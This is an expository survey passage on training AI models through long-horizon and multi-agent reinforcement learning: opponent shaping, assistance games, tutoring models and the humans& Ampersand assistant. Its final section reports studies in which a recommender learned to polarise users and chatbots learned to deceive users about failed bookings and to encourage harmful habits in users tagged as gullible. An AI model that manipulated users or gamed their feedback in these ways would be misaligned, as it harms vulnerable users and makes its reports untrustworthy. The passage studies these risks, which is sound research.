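For example, suppose a concession has an advantage of −0.2 for the agent and +0.6 for the partner, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If the sum of past advantages is +0.5, the adjusted advantage is $-0.2+0.9\times0.5\times0.6=+0.07$, so the agent learns to concede. If the sum is −0.5, the adjusted advantage is −0.47 and the agent learns to refuse.

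One of their tests resembles two assistants bargaining for different users. Each agent bids from 0 to 5 for each item, and an agent that bids $p$ against a bid of $q$ for an item worth $v$ to it earns $pv/\max(5,p+q)$. In an example with two items, each agent values a different item at 5 and the other at 1. If both agents bid 5 for both items, each earns 3. If they cooperate by bidding 5 for the item they value more and 1 for the other, each earns about 4.33. But if one agent bids 5 for both items while its partner cooperates, that agent earns about 4.67 and its partner earns about 2.67.

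Ordinary PPO agents learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and weren't exploited by an agent that always bid 5.

Duque and colleagues made both agents' values public in this test because their method estimates the partner's expected returns, which would otherwise have given it an unfair advantage over PPO. Those returns are hard to estimate when the partner is a person, because a chat product has no running record of what each turn is worth to the user.

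| Method | How far it looks ahead | What it needs from the partner |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | One learning step | Policy parameters or an estimate of them, rewards, and naive learning |
| Model-free shaping | Many episodes of learning | Its policy or a record of its behaviour, and many chances to practise |
| Advantage Alignment | Later rewards in the same game | Rewards, and a tendency to choose actions that pay |

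### Influence over the long run

A tutor can't read a student's parameters, but Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* that a rough idea of a partner's strategy is often enough. In their example, a self-driving car slows down to make the driver behind it slow down too. This works the first time, but if the car brakes for no apparent reason, the driver overtakes it the next time they meet.

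Their method, LILI, represents the partner's strategy in interaction $i$ as a short list of numbers $z^i$, which the agent never observes directly. An encoder predicts $z^{i+1}$ from what happened in interaction $i$. A decoder then uses that prediction to reconstruct the events and rewards of the next interaction, and its errors train both networks. Finally, the agent learns a policy that depends on the predicted strategy and maximises

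$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}R(s_t,z^i)\right],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an interaction and $R$ the reward at each step.

The objective contains no bonus for influence, but influencing the other agent can still increase the reward, because the agent's behaviour in one interaction affects the other's next strategy, $z^{i+1}$, and some strategies are easier to deal with than others. In an air hockey experiment with two robot arms, the opponent aimed away from wherever the learning robot had last blocked, and the robot learned to draw shots towards the place where it blocked best. For a tutor, an interaction would be a session, and $z^i$ might record whether the student currently tries a problem before asking for help. But LILI assumes that the strategy stays fixed within each interaction, whereas a student can give up halfway through a session.

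The discount factor can still make an agent give in too early. Kim and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents want to choose the same concert but prefer different ones. The partner, a simple learner, starts out preferring Stravinsky. The agent can go along with that, or keep choosing Bach and earn nothing until the partner switches, after which it earns 2 a round. If giving in pays 1 a round and the partner takes $W$ rounds to switch, holding out has the higher return when

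$$\frac{2\gamma^W}{1-\gamma}>\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{or}\qquad\gamma^W>\frac12.$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent should hold out for at most 13 rounds. At 0.99, the limit is 68.

Their method, FURTHER, removes the limit by maximising the long-run average reward instead:

$$\rho=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}r_t\right].$$

A finite wait then doesn't lower the average, which depends only on the behaviour the agents finally settle into. If no agent can raise its own average by changing its policy or its way of learning, they have reached what Kim and colleagues call an active equilibrium. In the experiment, FURTHER consistently led its partner to choose Bach, while LILI often settled for Stravinsky. Raising LILI's discount factor towards 1 made its learning unstable. In simulated sumo wrestling, FURTHER beat LILI 60.6% of the time.

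Averaging reward over unlimited time suits agents that interact forever. A student has perhaps thirty weeks before the exam, so a tutor that wastes ten of them in a power struggle with the student does real harm. FURTHER's objective values a slow route to a good habit as much as a fast one, although the practical version gives some weight to rewards along the way. A long but finite horizon seems better for teaching.

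### Shaping and self-play in language models

The agents in these experiments were small networks, but researchers have since tried similar ideas on language models. In *One Model, All Roles*, a single model plays every participant. This is an example of self-play, in which a model practises against copies of itself. The opponent improves as the model does, so the practice stays challenging.

*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models this way on two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Scores on reasoning benchmarks rose by up to 10%, without any training data from the subjects those benchmarks test. Habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values carried over from the games to mathematics. The training needed a safeguard that compares each reward with what the player in that role usually receives. Without it, the models gradually stopped writing out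 their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

*Stratagem* (2026) argues that this transfer is unreliable because only winning earns a reward. A model can win a card game by learning that a king beats a queen, which is useless in algebra. *Stratagem* therefore gives more credit to games whose reasoning looks likely to transfer. Neither project's benchmarks measure whether a model gets better at dealing with people. Games that one side must lose also seem poorly suited to preparing a model for tutoring, where the two sides aren't competing.

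In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), language models trained independently on games with room for cooperation moved to greedy play in every game tested, which matches the older result. The paper uses Advantage Alignment as a remedy, partly because it needs little extra computation.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adapts model-free shaping to language models and describes itself as the first such study. Its shapers steered other learning models towards outcomes that favoured the shaper in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken. Shaping led to cooperation in a stag hunt, where both players gain by trusting each other, and in a modified prisoner's dilemma. So shaping carries over from small networks to language models. But the partners were also models playing simple games with known payoffs, and a person learns differently from a model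 that updates after every batch of games.

### Influencing people in a kitchen

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) provide the best evidence with people in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used a version of the video game Overcooked in which two players fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it. Letting an agent experiment on people can be unsafe, so they trained theirs offline, using only records of people playing with each other.

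The first experiment used 25 recorded games. In five of them, one player had a side task of moving ingredients to counters, which the partner didn't know about. For the test, Hong and colleagues changed the scoring to make people's usual way of playing inefficient, so that the agent would have to change what its partner did. A soup earned double in one kitchen if the human delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes.

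In the first kitchen, the agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner, who then dropped an onion and served the soup. Nobody had used this strategy in the recorded games, though people had put plates down by mistake and picked up plates that happened to be nearby. The learning method, conservative Q-learning, combined these two behaviors. It estimates the return of each action, as a critic does, and lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data, because the data provide no evidence about them.

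In the second experiment, the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from their recent moves. It learned to block the way to the onions until the person started going for tomatoes, then return to its own work.

Ten people played with each trained agent, for 30 games of 400 time steps per method and kitchen. In the first experiment, the offline agent scored higher than agents that imitated people and one trained by self-play in a simulator. In the second, the agent that estimated strategies did best. Hong and colleagues then replaced the people with a program that always fetched onions. All the agents then did about equally well, which suggests the advantage came from changing what the people did.

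They also report that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. That is weaker evidence, because the first soup takes time to cook and people get better with practice.

This demonstrates influence on people, but with only ten players, and "long-term" meant the rest of a short game. Hong and colleagues leave conversation to future work. The experiments with LOLA, model-free shaping, Advantage Alignment and FURTHER described here used only artificial partners, so we can't tell from them whether a chatbot could shape a person's habits over months.

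### Cooperation or exploitation

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to "manipulate" how another player learns. The word fits some results better than others. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that model-free shaping commonly exploits its partners when it trains against naive learners and produces reciprocity when two shapers train together. In both cases, shapers use the same method and try to maximize only their own reward. The results differ because a second shaper can also influence how the first one learns.

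Users are usually in the naive learner's position, because a company can train its chatbot on millions of conversations while each user sees only their own. A chatbot rewarded for subscriptions could help freely until people depended on it, then withhold help unless they paid more, much as the shaper played tit-for-tat before defecting. Users can quit, which these games don't allow, but that defence works badly if they have come to rely on the product.

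Changing the objective changes what the same mathematics does. A general form of LOLA's objective is

$$\max_{\theta^1}\;W(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2).$$

LOLA sets $W=V^1$, so the agent considers its partner's interests only in order to steer the partner. With $W=V^2$, the agent acts as a coach, choosing behaviour that will leave its partner better off after learning from it. With $W=V^1+V^2$, it tries to increase their combined value. Giving an assistant and a person a shared reward is a research field of its own.

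Even a coach needs its partner's consent. A student who signs up for a tutor that openly withholds answers has agreed to have their study habits changed, but a student whose tutor secretly delays answers has not, though both might learn the same algebra. The kitchen agent couldn't speak, so it steered its partner by standing in front of the onions. A chatbot could explain that tomato soup earns double and let the person decide.

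The games also make it easy to check whether the partner gained, because the payoffs never change. If $V^2$ comes from a student's ratings and we set $W=V^2$, a tutor could again raise $W$ by persuading students to expect less. Hong and colleagues similarly blame wasted time and polarisation on recommender systems that influence people in pursuit of the wrong objective.

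## Learning to help individuals and groups reach their goals

If an assistant were rewarded only for helping a user reach their own goal, exploiting that user would not increase its reward. But the assistant has to infer that goal. A student who pastes in an algebra problem may want to learn the method, check a finished answer, or finish quickly so they can go to bed.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues made this a formal problem in 2016, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their assistance game is a Markov game in which a person and an assistant share one reward function, $R(s,a^H,a^A;\theta)$. Here $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^A$ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and $\theta$ stands for the person's goal. The person knows $\theta$. The assistant starts with only a probability for each possible goal and has to learn more from what the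 person does. Both try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^A_t;\theta)\right].$$

In this game a thumbs-up is evidence about $\theta$, and the assistant earns nothing for the click itself.

A simple example shows when the tutor should ask about the student's goal, which is either to learn the method or to check finished work. The rewards are as follows.

| Tutor's reply | Student wants to learn | Student wants to check |
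|---|---|---|
| Hint | 1 | 0 |
| Full solution | −1 | 1 |

If the tutor thinks there is a 60% chance that the student wants to learn, a hint earns 0.6 on average and a full solution earns −0.2. Asking "Have you tried it yet?" loses 0.1 for the time and patience it takes. If the answer reveals the goal, the tutor earns 1, for a total of 0.9. Asking is best whenever the tutor's probability that the student wants to learn is between 5% and 90%.

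If the student's answer points to the right goal only 80% of the time, asking scores 0.68 minus the 0.1 penalty for the question, or 0.58, which is slightly worse than the 0.6 from giving a hint straight away. But if the same goal applies to ten problems, asking once raises the total from 6.0 to 6.7 after the penalty, even if the tutor learns nothing more along the way. A tutor trained on all ten problems together would therefore ask this student, unlike one trained on a single problem at a time.

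Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint policy depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about the goal. They also show that the person often does better by acting in ways that reveal their goal than by acting as if they were alone. For example, a student might paste in a failed attempt because the tutor can learn more from it than from a neat copy of the question.

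The assistance game's weak point is its assumption that the person knows $\theta$ and that it stays the same. *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that goals in coaching are undefined at first and develop over the conversation. A student who hasn't decided whether to continue with mathematics has no settled goal for the tutor to discover, and the tutor's questions may help to form one. Somebody must then choose which version of the person defines the reward, as with Bob's changing taste for conspiracy theories.

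### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in very small settings. In 2025, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues tackled a much larger one in *AssistanceZero*, where an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, so the assistant can't store a probability for each.

Their method extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with search. In chess, the rules determine what each move does and who has won. Here, the reward depends on an unknown plan and the next state depends on what the person does, so the network has to predict both. Training works like this:

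1. The assistant builds alongside a model of a human player. The human model knows the plan.
2. The network reads the history and estimates which block belongs in each position. This serves as the assistant's belief about the goal.
3. It also predicts the player's next action and the reward still to come.
4. A search uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions, and the assistant picks an action that did well.
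5. After the game, training corrects the predictions using the real plan and the player's real actions, and moves the assistant's policy towards the choices that the search preferred.

Suppose the assistant earns 1 point for a correct block and loses 1 for a wrong one. If the network estimates a 70% chance that a position needs stone, placing stone there earns 0.4 points on average. At 40%, it loses 0.2, so the assistant should work elsewhere and use the person's next few blocks to narrow down the plan.

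The human model matters here for the same reason the simulator matters in chat. An assistant that practises with a perfectly efficient builder would treat every misplaced block as part of the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore combined imitation of recorded players with search, so that their simulated player pursued the plan but also behaved somewhat like a person.

AssistanceZero outperformed both imitation learning and reinforcement learning without search. In a human study, its assistant significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed to finish their buildings. This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to infer a complicated goal from a person's behaviour and act on it.

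Houses are an unusually convenient goal, however, because the plan doesn't change, every block is either right or wrong, and the assistant can repair a mistake by removing a block. What someone wants from a conversation can't be recorded as a grid of blocks. CollabLLM, the method that simulates ahead from each reply, also hides the user's goal from the assistant but keeps no separate record of which goals remain likely. A language model could keep one in words, such as "probably wants to learn, but is short of time tonight". Researchers could then check that record against the simulated user's real goal during training.

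### One reward for several models

Some goals need more than one assistant. Two language models might write different parts of a program, for example, and developers would find it hard to judge the value of each part alone. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAGRPO, a version of GRPO that trains several models with a shared reward.

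In MAGRPO's coding task, one model writes a helper function, the other writes the main function, and the finished program gets a single score. MAGRPO compares several attempts by the pair, as GRPO does for a single model, and gives both models the same advantage. If the group's average score is 0.6, an attempt that scores 1.0 gives each model an advantage of +0.4 before any scaling. Each model learns from its own text, but the shared score rewards it for writing something the other can use.

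Liu and colleagues found that this training improved cooperation in writing as well as coding. But a shared score brings back the credit assignment problem, now between partners. If the helper function is broken and the main function works around it, both models get full credit. Over many attempts, training should still favor good helper functions because they make success more likely, but each additional partner adds noise. The method also assumes that the partners have the same goal. A user and an assistant can share a reward this way only if the developer can measure what the user wants.

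Sotopia is a simulated social world in which language models play characters who bargain, ask favours or try to settle arguments, each with a private goal. One score isn't enough when characters have different goals. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train such a model by rewarding individual utterances on several dimensions, including how far the character reached its goal, what happened to the relationship and what the character learned.

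After a conversation, a language model reads the whole exchange and judges how much each utterance contributed to each result. In simplified form, the reward for utterance $t$ is

$$r_t=\sum_d w_d\,c_{t,d}\,G_d,$$

where $G_d$ is the final score on dimension $d$, $c_{t,d}$ is the credit given to the utterance and $w_d$ is the dimension's weight. Say two students both need the same study room, and one ends the conversation with 8 for the goal and 6 for the relationship. With equal weights, "Which days can't you move?" might get credits of 0.5 and 0.3, for a reward of 2.9. "I need Friday" might get 0.4 and 0, for a reward of 1.6. A reward model learns to predict these numbers, and GRPO then trains the character to write utterances that score well.

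The trained model scored 8.31 out of 10 for goal completion on the full set of Sotopia scenarios and 7.17 on a harder subset, which Yu and colleagues report as the best results at the time. Performance fell when they removed either the credit for single utterances or the extra dimensions.

The first of those findings seems to conflict with UserRL, where equal credit for every turn worked best. The results probably differ because UserRL's rules assigned credit based only on when rewards arrived, whereas in Sotopia-RL a language model had read the ending before it judged each utterance. That model's judgements may still be wrong. A language model also scores the final results, so the scores are weak evidence of how real people would feel after the same conversation.

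Social skill is also different from helping people. Sotopia's characters learn to reach the goals they were given. An assistant trained this way could become very good at getting a reluctant student to agree to another lesson, but this would benefit the student only if the developer had chosen a goal the student shared.

### What changes in a group

Ana, Ben and Chloe are revising for the algebra exam together and share a tutor. Ana is ahead and wants hard problems, but Ben and Chloe need to go over the basics. The table shows how much each student would benefit from two plans.

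| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Basics first | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 3 |

A tutor that maximises the total benefit to its students chooses hard problems, while one that tries to help the worst-off student as much as possible chooses the basics. More data on what the students want can't show which rule is right, because both rules use the same data. Whoever designs the reward decides how much each person's goal counts, even if they simply add up the benefits.

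People in a group also have a reason to mislead the assistant. In a game with one person and a shared reward, that person loses nothing by being honest about the goal. But if Ben says that hard problems are worth 0 to him instead of 2, their total falls to 11 and the tutor switches to the basics, which he prefers. If everybody learns to exaggerate, the tutor's beliefs about their goals become unreliable. An assistant trained only with honest simulated users would have no practice dealing with this.

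An assistant's buyer may not be one of its users. A school might buy the tutor to raise its pass rate, which the tutor could best do by concentrating on whichever student is closest to the pass mark. A manager might buy an assistant for a team and expect it to report who is behind. A shared assistant needs an explicit rule for conflicts between its buyer and its users, and the users need to know that rule.

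One alternative is to give each person their own assistant and let the assistants bargain, which makes it clear whom each one serves. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tried this with a marketplace in its Slack workspace, where each participant's Claude agent posted items, made offers and closed deals. Nobody could intervene once the experiment began, and the agents didn't consult their owners even during a bidding war. But people whose agents negotiate less well may do worse, and an agent that never consults its owner can't find out that they have changed their mind.

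Private information is another problem. Chloe may tell the tutor in a private session that she failed the last test. If the tutor uses this in the group session, it can choose better exercises for her. But it may also reveal that she is struggling, even without mentioning the test, because Ana will wonder why the tutor has suddenly returned to fractions. A reward based only on exam results would favour using everything the tutor knows. To protect Chloe, the developer has to penalise revealing what she said or keep the notes from private sessions out of the group conversation. Keeping the notes separate is safer but makes the tutor less useful to her.

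The assistant must also decide when to speak. In a one-to-one chat it replies to each message, but in a group most messages are meant for somebody else, so staying silent becomes one of its options. Suppose a comment has a 50% chance of giving Ben a benefit of 1, but the distraction is a loss of 0.1 for each of the other readers. With four other readers, the expected net benefit is 0.1. With nine, it is −0.4, so the tutor should keep quiet or write to Ben privately.

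An AI tutor can also help a group later by staying silent. If Ana is about to explain a step to Ben, both may learn more from her explanation than from the tutor's. Training that rewards only the tutor's messages will miss this benefit, because silence leaves no message to score. The developer has to include "send nothing" among the possible actions and score what the group achieves afterwards. Simulated groups also need members who help each other, or the tutor will learn that nothing gets done unless it speaks.

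### humans& and Ampersand

The start-up humans& has made the most complete attempt so far to combine these ideas in one product. According to Futurism, it raised $480 million within three months of its launch, at a valuation of $4.48 billion. Its founders came from Anthropic, xAI, Google and other large companies. In February, Renbarger (2026) reported in *Startups Target the Tricky Task of Making AI Seem More Human* that an early project was a messaging app built around AI.

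Liberal.gr's *Humans&* summarizes a January interview in which the founders told TechCrunch that assistants are built for single users and do little for the harder work of coordinating people. The company wanted a model that asks useful questions, remembers what matters over long periods and understands people's motives and relationships. To build it, the company would invest in long-horizon reinforcement learning and multi-agent training environments, so that the model could plan, revise and follow decisions over time. The intended users ranged from large businesses to families.

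*Humans&*, a short profile of the company by one of its investors, Scale Venture Partners, contrasts this with training for "single-turn task completion". It says the model should learn to clarify what users intend, propose plans and negotiate trade-offs, among other things. Neither account explains what the reward would be or how the model would choose between team members who disagree.

On 20 October 2026, humans& released Ampersand v0.1, an assistant it had trained on long, open-ended tasks with many versions of Persimmon, its simulated user. humans& claims that Ampersand is better at helping users reach their goals in simulations that last for months. This would be an important result if it also held for real people.

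However, the claim is about simulated users, and nobody has published a test of Persimmon with real people over months. Real people forget a weekly plan, fall ill or find it dull, but a simulated user might agree to the plan and then report having followed it in the next simulated week.

Other work gives reasons to expect some of the gain to disappear. Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer* describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which 451 people role-played customers with airline and retail problems. Customer-service agents scored higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Persimmon is a specialised simulator, so it may do better, but the same article reports a second study that compared simulated customers with real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Among those who didn't buy, resistance appeared in 25.1% of the real replies and only 13.5% of the simulated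 ones. An assistant trained on such simulated customers would learn to expect encouragement to work more often than it does with real people.

Trials with people also suggest that an AI coach can change how people feel about a goal without helping them make more progress toward it. Stanford University (2026) describes a test of Bloom, an exercise app with a language-model coach. Users with the coach increased their physical activity about as much as users of a version without it, but they came to see exercise as something they could do and enjoy. A simulation that counted this change in outlook as progress would show a benefit from the coach, even though the coach led to almost no additional exercise.

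Results for career goals are more favourable. In a preregistered randomised trial, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) found that help from a chatbot improved people's progress, which they attribute to a sense of being answerable to someone (*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*). To train for that effect, a developer would need simulated users whose effort also depends on whether they feel answerable, and would have to check that the feeling lasts as long in people as in the simulation.

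humans& itself admits that Ampersand sometimes coaches people who don't want coaching. The training tasks may explain this. If coaching is worth 1 to a user who wants it and costs 0.3 to one who doesn't, coaching everybody pays off on average whenever more than about 23% of users want it. Nearly everyone with a long, open-ended task may want some guidance, so training on those tasks would make coaching look like a good habit. It then becomes a nuisance for someone who only wants a word translated. Srinivas and colleagues found in a study of 155 coaching conversations that users cared a great deal about whether an agent did its basic job, so a warm manner is unlikely to make up for ignoring the request.

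The company, which was founded to help people work together, also reports that Ampersand scored lower on Teamwork than Anthropic's Claude Fable. This suggests that practice with simulated users doesn't necessarily make a model better at collaboration than a strong general model, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the training method.

The scores alone don't show which reward produced the improvement, how much of it came from the longer horizon, or how conflicts between users affected training. To measure the effect of the longer horizon, humans& would have to train a second assistant from the same starting model, with the same simulators and amount of practice, but reward it only for single conversations.

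### Tutors trained by reinforcement learning

Tutoring is the clearest test of whether this kind of training helps, because ordinary assistants are weak at it. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The models scored lowest on support for learning and developing skills, where they showed the desirable behaviours in 45.9% of tests and avoided the undesirable ones in only 16.3%.

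humans& trained a separate model, Ampersand Tutor, starting from GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It tested the tutor on TutorMoments. For this benchmark, Ai2 had experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real one-to-one lessons and mark the points where the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier to start and pushing the student to do more of the reasoning. The model under test receives the transcript up to one of those points and takes over.

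| Model | Usual prompt | Evaluation-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.500 | – |
| Ampersand Tutor | 0.754 | 0.919 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.926 |

Training raised the score by 0.254 under the usual prompt, and switching to the evaluation-aware prompt, which informs the model about the test, raised the trained tutor's score by another 0.165. So a large part of what the benchmark measures is whether a model has learned that it should behave like a tutor. Testing the base model, GLM-5.3, with the evaluation-aware prompt would show how much training adds when the model already has that information. Ampersand Tutor's near tie with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, is impressive for a model built on GLM-5.3, but it doesn't show that training taught the tutor something a good prompt couldn't.

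The lesson is real up to the decision point, but in the scoring, an AI also played the student after the tutor's reply. This simulated student may understand hints too easily.

Published research on training tutors has relied on simulated students too, but it describes the reward in more detail. In 2025, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues trained a tutor with seven billion parameters in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. After each simulated lesson, the student model tries the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts gives $r_{\text{sol}}$. Judge models decide whether the tutor taught well without giving the answer away, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if they approve and 0 if they don't. The reward is

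$$r=r_{\text{sol}}+\lambda(r_{\text{ped}}-1).$$

The second term matters because the student is tested on the same problem the tutor just discussed. Suppose students solve it 80% of the time after a tutor reveals the answer and 60% of the time after hints. Revealing the answer earns more reward when $\lambda=0$, but hints earn more once $\lambda$ is above 0.2. By varying $\lambda$, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues could choose how much immediate success to give up for better teaching. Their tutor performed about as well as larger commercial models, including Google's LearnLM, and kept more of its reasoning ability than tutors trained to imitate single replies.

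In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, also from 2025, Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues look only one step ahead, to the student's next response. They generate several possible tutor messages for each point in a lesson. A student model predicts how likely each message is to lead to a correct response, and GPT-4o grades each message against a list of good teaching practices. They then use DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model to prefer the better messages. The simulated student gave more correct responses with the resulting tutor, which matched GPT-4o's teaching quality.

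Training a tutor on a student's immediate responses is easier than training it on outcomes over months, but it can reward the wrong help. A very leading question produces a correct response and may leave the student unable to start the next problem alone. Testing the student without the tutor on a new problem of the same type would reduce the reward for this shortcut. Testing again a week later would reduce it further, though a simulated student would need to forget in a believable way.

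In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025), 189 educators played learners in blind comparisons between models, and 206 experts took part in the assessment. Teachers know the mistakes that students make and can react to an unexpected explanation, so they test a model better than an AI student does. But they already understand the material, so they can't show whether a beginner would have learned it.

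*Tutor CoPilot* (2025) describes a randomised trial with more than 700 human tutors and 1,000 students from underserved communities, in which a language model suggested to some of the tutors what to say next. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points among students of lower-rated tutors. The model cost about $20 per tutor per year. It wasn't a tutor trained by reinforcement learning, and the human tutors could ignore its bad suggestions. The trial still gives a useful sense of scale, because it found a detectable gain in what real students mastered, at a cost low enough for the gain to matter, whereas a rise of 0.254 on a benchmark has no known equivalent in mastered topics.

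## Experiments in which training taught models to manipulate users

Several experiments have tested whether models learn to act on the incentive to influence users. Nearly all used simulated users, because deliberately teaching a model to manipulate real people would be hard to justify.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes a user's opinions to earn more engagement later. To see whether a learning algorithm would find this strategy, they simulated a recommender that shows one user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each click earned a reward of 1. The recommender's only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked.

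The five simulated users had different tastes. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the simulation so that seeing an article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. They based this on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

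The recommender learned through Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each situation, with a discount factor of 0.999. Its learned policy had three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent about a quarter of the session testing reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked. Then it switched to left-wing articles, which the user was now much more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and the policy worked the same way on users who hadn't appeared in training.

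This strategy increases total clicks only over a long horizon. Suppose one right-wing article raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking left-wing articles from 40% to 48%. Showing that article loses 0.3 expected clicks now and gains 0.08 on each left-wing article that follows, so at least four must follow for total clicks to increase. A recommender trained only on the next click would never choose this strategy.

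Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation by hand, so their results don't measure how strong the effect is in people. They show that an ordinary algorithm will find and use such an effect if one exists. This may not hold for the neural-network versions of Q-learning used in industry, because the study used a simple form that is guaranteed to approach the best policy, and the neural-network versions lack that guarantee. The simulated users also couldn't leave, whereas a real reader might close the app after seven articles they dislike.

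They also found that a crude rule earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best. This adds to their concern, because training kept settling on the harmful policy even though a safer one earned about as much reward. But about three of the ten random articles come from the opposing side, so the crude rule also polarised partisan users, though in a less targeted way.

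### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings

The main experiment with language models needed a much shorter horizon. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built four environments and trained chatbots on users' reactions to conversations of one or two turns.

| Environment | Situation | Turns | What the chatbot learned |
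|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | The user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | 2 | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | 2 | To leave out the risks |
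| Political-questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | 1 | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well almost everywhere at the start. Training then repeated the following cycle:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users. In most environments, another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct plays them.
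2. The user model rates each reply from 1 to 10, from the user's point of view.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training ignores the rest.
4. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) makes the chatbot's replies in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely. Unlike DPO, it doesn't need two replies to the same message, so it suits the ratings that a chat product collects.
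5. The updated chatbot starts new conversations, until ratings stop rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and then became more extreme. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wrote that she was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot praised the plan and told her how to keep colleagues from noticing. This is surprising because KTO only reinforces replies the chatbot already writes, and a safety-trained model rarely writes such replies. Small differences in tone between acceptable replies were apparently enough to start the drift towards harmful ones.

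Williams and colleagues call this behaviour "feedback gaming", meaning that the chatbot gets good ratings in ways that harm or deceive the user. They avoid the word "tampering" because it suggests a deeper change in what people want, whereas the chatbot exploits weaknesses users already have.

Problem behaviour also rose sharply in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler training method that only imitates the best-rated conversations gave similar results more slowly. Some of the behaviour also spread to other tasks, as when a chatbot trained only on action-advice lied about failed bookings.

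### Targeting 2% of users

The first therapy-talk experiments unrealistically assumed that every user rewards harmful encouragement. Many people who ask for help with a gambling habit would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning they would rate harmful encouragement highly. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

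Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. In two conversations with a model trained with 10% of users gameable, a man three days off methamphetamine asked whether a small amount would get him through the week. The conversations were identical except for the notes about him and the chatbot's replies. The chatbot told him to go ahead when the notes described him as dependent on its guidance, but helped him plan a week without the drug when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

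An invented example shows why so small a group can have this effect. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 7. With 2% gameable users, the average ratings are:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everybody | 2.14 |
| Advise everybody | 6.96 |
| Encourage gameable users, advise the rest | 7.04 |

The targeted policy scores only 0.08 points higher on average, but four points higher in each conversation with a gameable user. The selection step can magnify this advantage. Positive examples make up a sixteenth of all conversations, or 6.25%, so if gameable users gave the highest ratings, the 2% of conversations involving them could supply almost a third of the positive examples.

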